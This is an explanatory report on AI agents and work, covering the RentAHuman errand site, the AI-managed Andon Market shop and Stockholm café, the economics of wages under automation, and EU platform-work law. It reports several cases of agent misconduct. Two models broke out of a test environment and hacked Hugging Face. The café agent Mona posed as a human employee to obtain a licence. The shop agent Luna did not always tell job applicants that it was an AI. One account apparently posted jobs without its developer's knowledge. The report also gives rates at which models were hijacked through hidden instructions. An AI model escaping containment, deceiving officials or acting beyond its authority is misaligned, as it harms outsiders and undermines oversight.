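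Another explanation for the harm agents have done is that human criminals have better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 to steal data and extort money, letting it choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Another criminal, with little technical skill, used Claude to build and sell ransomware. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a sharp rise in attacks by people using automated tools with cheap open models, and judged that the methods were faster and cheaper but not new.

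In none of these cases did a safe supplier lose a customer to an unsafe one. A thief wouldn't buy an agent that refuses to steal, so the supplier of a careful ticket agent lost no sale. If this explains most of the harm, better policing and computer security would matter more than certificates for agents.

Some incidents had no criminal behind them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*. Paliskara and colleagues also cite reports of a swarm of OpenAI agents that took over a public German wiki. These incidents are strong evidence that agents can harm outsiders when nobody intends it, but weak evidence that markets favour such agents, because the Hugging Face models were under test and nobody had chosen them over safer ones.

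The agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings for its user fits the crowding-out argument better, but it is a single case, and there is no sign that the agent won customers by being ruthless.

The rival explanation accounts well for the deliberate attacks, and the breakouts look more like failures of testing. Unsafe agents could still crowd out safer ones later, because criminals and careless suppliers can use the same free models, and enough fraud could put honest buyers off.

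### The four conditions in late 2026

Buyers still find it hard to judge quality, but those who can pay for testing or read the trackers are better off than they were. Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to use. But a furniture association that buys a finished ticket agent may not know which model runs it, and the supplier can change the model later. Rankings also depend on the test. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked worst for cheating in Gray Swan's results, while two Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. A buyer would need to know which weakness matters for selling tickets. Hidden quality is therefore a serious problem for small buyers and a smaller one for large firms.

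Agents can harm outsiders wherever they share a budget, a calendar or the open internet, even if each one is only trying to help its user. It is less certain whether suppliers avoid paying for that harm. OpenAI is easy to find and able to pay, but a small supplier that has built an agent on a free model is less likely to be.

Newcomers can easily get a capable model. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and people can alter them to remove their safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025). Open models are also easier to hijack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A newcomer that picks a free model to save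 money may therefore start with a less secure agent, which is the link between low cost and low safety that the argument needs. But it still has to find customers and a way to take payment, and most firms have so far kept their agents away from unknown ones.

Few agents can pay for themselves. IT Brew reports that the best agents succeed on about a fifth of projects in the Remote Labor Index. At that rate, an agent that took every project would earn about $120 per attempt, less than the $150 it might spend on computing. If competition pushed fees down to 61% of the client's budget, as open bidding did in Chiu and colleagues' simulation, the same agent would earn about $73 per attempt. An agent that could identify the jobs it can finish might already make a profit. The success rate has been rising quickly, so this condition could change faster than the other three.

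## What happened when AI agents hired people

An agent can hire people before it can support itself, because a person or company can put up the money. Two experiments that began in 2026, the errands website RentAHuman and the San Francisco shop Andon Market, work this way. An agent called Luna runs the shop. People did part of the hiring in both experiments, though headlines have described the AI as the boss.

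To tell whether a machine hired people or people hired through a machine, it helps to ask who set the goal, who held the money, who owed the worker the legal duties of an employer, and who could overrule the agent. It also matters who chose the worker and decided what the work would be. The manager of a chain bakery, for example, pursues someone else's goal with someone else's money, and head office can overrule the manager, but the manager still picks the new baker.

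### Booking a person through software

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. Liteplo built it in a day and a half by having an AI write the code, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers post profiles listing their skills, location and hourly rate.

Human customers use the site in a browser. An agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol, which lets it call outside tools, or through a programming interface that accepts requests from any software with a key. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that a connected agent can search profiles by skill, place and price and book someone directly, or publish a listing and let people apply.

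Suppose the organiser of the furniture fair wants to know whether the hall's loading door is clear. An agent could find someone who lives near the hall and offer them $25 for a photograph of the door. RentAHuman would hold the $25 in escrow until the agent or the organiser approved the photograph. This arrangement covers several steps of the delegation procedure that Tomašev and colleagues proposed. But a customer can close a listing without accepting anyone, so escrow doesn't protect people who did the work as part of their application.

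### Far more applicants than jobs

RentAHuman's count of its workers rose fast and then almost stopped growing. The site claimed 539,000 within two weeks of its launch and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). On 3 December it claimed about 787,000. Many of these people may never have looked for work there. A lawyer writing in JURIST signed up mostly out of curiosity. In the first days, when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers found only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes's *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 post-office pickup job drew 30 applicants but remained undone.

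In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter with plenty of experience in casual work describes earning nothing in two days on the site.

Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, measured the shortage of work. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 public listings. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, so the listings offered 12,049 places in total. Customers had filled 295 of these places, or 2.4%. The paper at one point gives 295 as the number of listings filled, but that cannot be right, because 168 of the 303 were still open. One of its tables gives the share of places filled as 0.8%.

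The paper also gives two totals for applications. Even the lower one, about 30,000, is roughly 100 for every filled place. The median listing paid $25 per worker, so at that rate an average application would be worth about 25 cents. The actual figure was probably lower, because about two thirds of the filled places were in nine listings, mostly social-media campaigns, and such campaigns often paid around a dollar.

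Some people may have worked without pay. Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no accepted worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that the customers collected the work during the application stage and then closed the listing. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. This single trial doesn't show how common the practice is. Some customers may instead have changed their minds, though they would more naturally have chosen the label "cancelled", which 50 other listings carried.

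### Who posted the listings

Customers posted 204 of the 303 listings through the website. The other 99, or 32.7%, came through programmatic channels, meaning the Model Context Protocol or the programming interface.

A listing from one of these channels does not prove that an agent acted alone, because a person can write a short program that posts listings or approve each listing that an agent drafts. Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound because an agent can also operate a browser and pass for a human customer. That is fair as an estimate of the share posted by software, but the share that agents posted on their own initiative could be far smaller.

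There were further signs of automation. The busiest programmatic account posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart. Several accounts reused the same wording. One system paid people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, to confirm its opening hours, then send the answer to an address that only a program could read. These signs are good evidence that software posted the listings, but a simple script without AI would leave the same signs.

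A few listings look more like an agent's own idea. An account named after a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave exact measurements, and explained, "I need a body". A third, called Clawdia, asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30. A person may still have given the order in each case. The man in Barcelona, for example, could easily have asked for the drink himself.

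Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a poster was human. The site's records labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used programmatic channels.

Some of the listed work was harmful, including fraud, impersonation and fake activity on social media. Seven simple screening rules, such as checking for requests to continue the conversation elsewhere, flagged 52 listings, or 17.2%. Mehta and Deshkumar had judged 51 of them harmful. But they wrote the rules after reading these same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The paper's detailed categories also add up to only 35 listings, or about 12%.

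Neither figure is evidence that agents are worse customers than people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older studies in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, involved some kind of abuse. Some of the harmful listings on RentAHuman also came from customers using a browser. Their sample covers only the site's first weeks, with 57% of the listings from launch week.

By late 2026 RentAHuman was seeking human customers as well as agents. Its early home page read "AI needs your body", but on 3 December its slogan was "Hire humans for any task". Its suggested tasks included standing with a sign on a busy corner, comparing designs and testing an app. Customers could choose a worker themselves or have an agent choose. The page gave the number of profiles but not the number of jobs done or the money paid. RentAHuman would have good reason to publish impressive figures for either,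 so demand is probably still small.

### A shop with an agent in charge

Andon Market is better evidence about AI managers, because people have held steady jobs there for months. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023 to test how agents handle real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the lab took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. The lab told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. The lease committed the lab to $270,000 in rent, far more than Luna had to spend.

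Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It designed the shop's brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email, phone and Slack. Some of its choices were odd, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and putting the 999 spare ones on sale.

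People kept several controls over Luna. Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise, although Petersson says Luna has full autonomy apart from the lease, which the founders had to sign. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the worker's pay, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

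### How Luna hired its staff

Luna advertised on Indeed and other job sites and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It offered some applicants a job after a single call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna hired two full-time workers, and according to Pirate Wires (2026), it had hired three people by the time of the first dismissal. Andon Labs employs them all, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The lab says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

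When an applicant remarked on the missing picture, Luna said it was an AI and had no face. But it did not always volunteer this. It told an Andon Labs employee that leading with the fact in a job advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna may well have been right, since few Americans in the Quinnipiac poll would accept an AI supervisor. But candidates who don't know their manager would be an AI cannot turn the job down for that reason.

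Luna was worse at arranging shifts than at filling jobs. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026). The Next Web dates the failure to the following day, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also scheduled too few people on busy weekends until the lab discussed the problem with it.

Luna's control over payments could leave staff unable to make a sale. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs. Customers order by picking up a telephone in the shop and talking to Luna, which was offline that day, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take their money. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

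### The first dismissal

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which it believes no AI manager had done before. Nearly all the details come from the lab, which benefits from attention whether Luna does well or badly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool. But the logs are unflattering enough to be believable, and they show who decided what.

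Luna had written an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had any basic rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna forgave every case, according to the logs in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. When the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna told them not to rush because the shop was always quiet at that hour, and they clocked in at 11:08. Because the policy counted only unexcused lateness, Luna's kind replies may have kept the employee from breaking it.

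By then Luna had lost track of the handbook. Andon Labs staff told it to search its memory, and it found the policy and proposed a verbal warning because it had no record of an earlier formal step. A staff member then told Luna that the employee had already had formal conversations about the problem, and asked it to consider whether this was really the right person for the job. Luna recommended dismissal. Petersson admitted that the question was leading, according to *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Luna advised that a person should break the news, and lab staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

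Luna's own first answer was a warning, and it moved to dismissal after a person gave it a new fact and a strong hint. The new fact alone might have been enough, since the handbook allowed dismissal when warnings had failed. The logs do not fit The Next Web's account that Luna itself had been issuing warnings for months.

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The replays tested whether a model would dismiss the employee once someone raised the question, but Luna's weakness was that it never raised the question itself. Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

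A newer model had the same weakness. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

Luna could react firmly to a single serious event. When the employee it later dismissed sent a message about leaving the shop while working alone, Luna told them to stop and come back at once. It checked the door camera, saw the shop was empty, and reported the incident to its "Board", its name for the people it answers to. It seems to have had more trouble adding up many small events, each easy to forgive. It was also hasty in choosing a replacement. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right qualifications.

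The staff disagree about working for Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He said he was more worried about the shop's losses than about the dismissal. Felix Carson, another employee, told Perrigo that he found the arrangement deeply unpleasant and stayed because he needed a job.

### Sales, costs and the other premises

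The shop has never made a profit. Soon after the opening, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, according to Good Morning America. By May, Luna estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. The bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. That drop averages about $7,800 a month, in line with Luna's estimate. At this rate the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

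The real loss may be larger. After rent, Luna's estimate leaves $6,800 a month for everything else. This would pay two full-time workers less than $20 an hour even if the shop spent nothing on stock or electricity. Either the staff work less than full time or the estimate omits some costs, perhaps because the lab pays them.

These losses are weak evidence about AI managers in general. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not open a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Curiosity about the AI probably helped sales. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna acknowledged that some customers came for the novelty, but that this would not sustain a three-year lease. An ordinary owner might close such a shop, but Andon Labs also gets research and publicity from it.

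An agent called Mona runs the lab's café in Stockholm, which opened in spring 2026 and took in 10,000 kronor (about $1,068) in its first week. According to Fortune (2026), Mona advertised the jobs, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. It hired two baristas. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection.

The baristas soon began correcting their manager. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers can see and named it the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. Mona also posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it expected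 officials to give priority to a human.

Andon Labs has had more financial success with vending machines, which need no shop staff. An agent called Claudius ran the first one, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius initially lost money and let customers talk it into steep discounts. With newer models and better tools, the business became profitable and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that the agent had become much better at sourcing goods and setting prices, but that its eagerness to please still made it easy to exploit. Eagerness to please could also explain why Luna forgave so many late arrivals.

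### Who did the hiring

The answers to the four questions differ between the two ventures, and so does who chose the worker. On RentAHuman, all of these also depend on how the customer posted the job.

| | RentAHuman, through the website | RentAHuman, through software | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The customer | Usually whoever runs the software, though an agent may add jobs of its own | Andon Labs |
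| Who held the money | The customer, then the site | The operator, then the site | Andon Labs, which gave Luna a budget and a card |
| Who owed an employer's duties | Unsettled | Unsettled, and the worker may not know who the operator is | Andon Labs |
| Who could overrule the agent | Usually no agent involved | The operator, if anyone is watching | Andon Labs staff |
| Who chose the worker | The customer | The agent or its operator | Luna, with the lab's staff deeply involved in the dismissal |

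RentAHuman is mostly a place where people hire people. JURIST points out that an agent there usually works for a company or a developer. When the company or developer sets the job and the price and the agent only finds someone to do it, the agent acts as a recruitment agency. The seven jobs from the coding assistant's account would be different if the developer really didn't know about them, because the agent would then have decided for itself that it needed a person.

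Luna is much closer to being a manager. It judged the applicants, made the offers, set the shifts and told people what to do. The lab supplied the money and could overrule Luna, but a bakery chain's head office does the same with its managers. However, the lab also had to remind Luna that the staff handbook existed and suggest that an employee who was late for most shifts might be wrong for the job, which a head office doesn't normally have to do. Without the lab's intervention, the employee would probably have kept coming in late.

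Agents hired few people in either case. In the 303 listings, customers had filled about 0.3% of the places offered through the Model Context Protocol, the channel built for agents, compared with 1.1% of those offered through the website. Andon's agents had hired five people in San Francisco and Stockholm by August, not counting any replacement for the employee who lost their job.

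## Would people gain from being hired by machines?

The staff at Andon Market have guaranteed pay and full legal protection because a company, Andon Labs, is their formal employer. Without a company as the employer, a person who works for an agent depends on how much the agent will pay and on whether anyone is held responsible when something goes wrong.

### Why an agent that is better at everything may still hire

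A lawyer who types faster than anyone else in the office may still hire a typist, because typing takes time away from clients. The decision depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the time. This is an example of comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain why a country that makes everything with less labour than its neighbour still gains from trading with it.

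For an agent, the opportunity cost is mainly the best other use of its computing. Suppose a task takes an agent one computing-hour and takes a person five hours. The highest hourly wage the agent will pay is

w = c × m / h

where c is what a computing-hour is worth elsewhere, m the computing-hours the agent would need and h the hours the person needs. If a computing-hour is worth $50 elsewhere, the agent will pay up to 50 × 1 / 5 = $10 an hour. If chips become plentiful and a computing-hour is worth only $2, it will pay up to 40 cents. The person works as well as before in both cases, and the agent is no better at the task. With a legal minimum wage of $15, the agent would hire nobody at either price.

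If briefing the person and checking the work costs another $30, only $20 of the $50 is left, and the highest wage falls to $4 an hour. When a computing-hour is worth $2, nothing is left for wages. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison in which people are to a very advanced AI what ants are to people. Some argue that even ants would be worth trading with, since a far more capable being still has better uses for its time. But people do not hire ants, partly because nobody can explain a job to them. People can follow instructions, so dealing with them costs less, but it always costs something.

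Workers may also get much less than the highest wage an agent would pay. RentAHuman had about 100 applications for every place filled, and such competition tends to push pay down towards the least that a suitable applicant will accept. An agent willing to pay $10 an hour could then hire someone for $4. That wage might still attract workers in poor countries, but they may be unable to collect it. In a JURIST commentary, a lawyer who registered from Iran writes that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which exclude many people in countries with weak banks or under sanctions. The lawyer learned that the site's bounties were not available in Iran.

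### A ceiling set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages when AI can do every kind of work and computing keeps growing. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, finds that in the long run wages cannot rise above

W = A × C

where C is the computing needed to reproduce an hour of a person's work, in the most computing-hungry task that person can do, and A is the extra output that one more unit of computing brings. The earlier example follows the same rule. An hour of human work there saves a fifth of a computing-hour, so at $50 the ceiling is $10. If the wage went any higher, firms would use computers.

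Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not protect people better than this, even if they specialised in whatever computers do relatively badly. If only people produced something essential to growth, such as energy, their output would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. Owners of computing would therefore use some of it to produce energy too, and people working there would earn only the value of the computing their work saved. People who kept less essential work to themselves would earn less than the ceiling, because at the ceiling it would be profitable to automate their work.

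Under these assumptions, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. It cannot exceed

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing equivalent of all human work and Q is the computing that machines supply. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then equal at least 8 × 10²⁵. The world's computing would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. At the higher estimate for the brain it would take about 23 years. These figures are very rough, because software may need much more or much less computing than a brain does for the same job.

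Wages do not have to fall when workers' share of income shrinks. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before computers could do any work. In the proof, a small group of workers moves into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to output, so the move cannot raise output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they produce inside it.

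The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need land and electricity, they have to outbid the AI economy for both. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to expand the supply of such resources, which would limit the loss. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers can lose a lot.

How much workers lose as automation spreads depends on what limits it. If the limit is a shortage of computing, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the computing, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate, pay in a trade can drop suddenly. Workers earn a premium while only they can do the trade's last unautomated task, and they lose it when somebody works out how to automate that task.

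### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) start from different assumptions and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They rank all tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. The effect on wages depends on whether automation outpaces investment in machines. Automation lowers wages by moving work from people to machines, while investment raises wages by increasing output and making the people who do the remaining tasks scarcer.

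A small version of their model shows how this works. Suppose a person alone produces $10 worth of goods an hour, and a machine does as much as a person in any task it can do. Suppose also that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If machines can do a share s of the tasks and there are n machines per worker, output per hour of work, Y, and the hourly wage, w, are

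Y = 10 / (s²/n + (1 − s)²)

w = Y² × (1 − s)² / 10

These formulas hold until s reaches n/(n + 1). Beyond that point people and machines are interchangeable, and the wage stays at $10.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per hour of work | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 50% | 3 | $30 | $22.50 |
| 75% | 3 | $40 | $10 |
| 75% | 9 | $80 | $40 |
| 100% | 9 | $100 | $10 |

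When automation spreads from half the tasks to three quarters, the wage falls by more than half, even though output rises and a quarter of the tasks still need people. If investors then triple the number of machines, the wage rises to $40. Once machines can do everything, it falls back to $10 however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, there are always harder tasks left, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever. In two others, human work has a maximum complexity, which machines reach after 20 years in one and five in the other. These timelines are assumptions based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Output in both grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly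 automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment catches up.

The collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof. In the table, the wage after full automation is $10, exactly what people earned without machines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy without computing, whereas Korinek and Suh measure the fall from what people earn while machines still need them. Today's stand builders already work with vans, cranes and power tools, so Korinek and Suh's comparison is closer to their situation. The $10 result also depends on the model's assumptions. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up scientific progress, everything becomes more productive and wages rise. When they add scarce raw materials, wages do worse.

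### Stand builders, gardeners and former accountants

Physical work resembles the fourth scenario in reverse. If AI automates office work first, pay for builders and electricians should rise for a while because they do tasks that machines can't. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate depends on this period.

In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan expect many displaced office workers to seek work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which would push down pay in those jobs. Machinists, plumbers and masons are safer until robots improve, because their trades take longer to learn, but former office workers will eventually retrain for those as well.

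The size of the effect depends on how many people move. In the textbook model in which output grows with the number of workers to the power of 0.6, pay changes with the number of workers to the power of −0.4. Doubling the number of manual workers therefore multiplies their pay by

2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76

AI guidance would have to make each worker about a third more productive to cancel this out. With the 1.5-fold gain at the low end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, pay would be 14% higher. If the number of manual workers tripled, pay would be about 3% lower even with that gain. These figures assume that customers keep paying the same prices. If cheaper labour and better planning lower the price of a stand, builders keep less of the gain and exhibitors get more.

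Who else gets the gain depends on competition between AI companies. If a few companies can charge high prices, the Rajans expect them and their investors to be the only winners. If many sell similar models cheaply, the firms that use AI can cut prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere and lets people's savings go further. The Rajans think current trends favour competition. They also point out that generous unemployment benefits reduce hiring by raising the wage that employers must offer. But these benefits also make it easier for a worker to refuse a super-agent's terms, and being able to refuse is part of the gain.

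### Human contact and the spending of the rich

Many people would object that customers will always want some things from a person. A hotel guest may prefer a human receptionist, and a couple may want a human priest. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", which society keeps for people even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs can keep labour scarce and wages rising even after full automation becomes possible.

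Restrepo doubts that the preference for a human touch is so firm, and asks whether patients would really insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew them thoroughly and was available at any hour. In Restrepo's model, a machine can make up for lacking the human touch by using extra computing. People can still keep such work if that computing costs too much, but there is a limit to what they can earn.

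That reasoning works for therapy, where a patient mainly wants to feel better, but less well when customers are paying for something because a person did it, as with handmade furniture or a live concert. Computing can't replace the person in those cases, so Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply. Garicano cites experiments in which people valued a scarce good less when a machine had made it, which is some evidence that this demand exists.

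The owners of computing would also have a lot of money to spend. Wages are now assumed to be about 60% of output. If output grew tenfold and the people receiving the income spent 6% of it on work they insisted people do, that spending alone would match today's total wages. Nobody knows whether they would spend 1% or 20%. This spending would help even the people who work for super-agents, because an agent has to offer more to a steward who could wait tables instead. Restrepo also suggests taxing the income from computing to pay everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource like land.

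### Whose worker is it?

In ordinary agency law, a person can authorise somebody else, such as an estate agent, to make contracts for them. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the user of an AI agent also delegates authority. According to JURIST, the worker's contract must be with somebody other than the AI agent, because the agent cannot owe wages. That could be the developer, the company that owns the account or the website.

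For most jobs, it should be easy to tell who the worker's contract is with. If the furniture makers' association tells its super-agent to hire four stewards, the contract is clearly with the association. It is harder to tell if the agent hires 40, because it had no authority to hire the other 36 and they had no way of knowing that. Courts can still bind an employer that led outsiders to believe its agent had the authority. That would help the extra stewards if the association had put its name on the advert, but not if they had dealt only with an account called Clawdia.

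Once a court has identified the other party, it has to decide whether the worker is an employee, which in many countries determines the right to a minimum wage, sick pay and compensation for injuries. Courts have disagreed for a decade about gig workers, who get their jobs through apps. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, because Uber tightly controlled their fares and routes. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court decided the opposite about similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's highest court reversed its position in 2025 after Uber changed its app.

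JURIST argues that agents strengthen the case for treating workers as employees, because the more exactly software specifies a job, the less it looks like independent work. Super-agents have a strong reason to be exact, since precisely described work is easiest for them to check. A steward who takes the same agent's shifts every week, at fixed times and with a photograph after each task, looks much like an employee, unlike someone who photographs a loading door once for $25.

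### What the European rules cover

The most detailed law on software that manages people is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to any person or company that provides a service online, at a customer's request, by organising paid work using automated monitoring or decisions. If the facts indicate that such a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

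Several of its rules would matter to people hired by an agent. Platforms must tell applicants about any automated systems used to select them before selection begins, which Luna did not always do without being asked. A human must make any decision to dismiss or suspend a worker. Workers can demand a written explanation and a review, with an answer within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the power to overrule it, and their employer may not punish them for doing so. Platforms may not process workers' private conversations, a rule that would be hard to follow if a super-agent listened to a builder through a microphone all day.

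Whether the directive covers a particular agent depends on who runs it. *EU Platform Work Directive*, by the employment law firm Littler, expects the definition to reach well beyond delivery apps, for example to freelancing websites. A company that sold super-agents to organise stewards for many trade fairs would probably fall within it. The association that uses its own agent to hire stewards probably would not, because it isn't selling a service that organises labour. Ordinary employment law would protect those stewards if they were employees, but it was written for human managers.

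RentAHuman is a borderline case because it is unclear whether it organises the work or only lets others do so. If nobody can find out who operates an agent, the presumption of employment cannot be applied to anyone, since the definition requires a natural or legal person. Poland's draft law goes further than the directive by also applying the presumption to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

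Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

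A directive binds governments rather than companies, so workers in the late countries mostly cannot yet use the new rules against a platform. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes a trade-union researcher who fears that the Czech government could use the new law to cut protection in other jobs.

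The directive's duties to assess risks and prevent accidents protect only workers who count as employees. Human Rights Watch cites a German study in which delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. In its own interviews in other countries, the organization found injured gig workers who had no sick pay or compensation. If a self-employed builder falls because a super-agent sent too few people to put up a tall stand, the builder may have to identify the agent's operator and sue.

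A new treaty would close some of this gap. The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), adopted in June, requires countries to prevent injuries to all platform workers, whether or not they are employees. It lets workers leave dangerous work without punishment, which would protect a builder who smelled gas. It also covers platforms that only "facilitate" work, a word that fits RentAHuman better than the directive's definition does. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after two countries have done so.

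### Doing one harmless part of a crime

People hired by an agent can help someone stalk another person without knowing it. In JURIST's example, someone asks an agent to find out where another person goes each day. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph a different address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked at a third address at night. Each errand looks harmless to the worker doing it, because only the agent and the person who gave the order have information about all three.

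English criminal law has long protected people who unknowingly carry out part of someone else's crime. Krook explains that under the rule of the innocent agent, the person who planned the crime is guilty and the unknowing helper is not. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. A worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may lose this protection, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

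The rule works when a person planned the crime, but an agent can plan one that no person intended. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and run its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and software cannot have a guilty mind. A court could convict only the workers who realised what was going on. If the user is anonymous, the workers may also be the only people the police can find, and Krook expects strong pressure to hold them responsible.

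Krook assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the worker in five such scenarios, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations and no liability in nine. These counts overstate the gap, because five of the nine are for the agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and because a victim mainly needs one responsible party who can pay.

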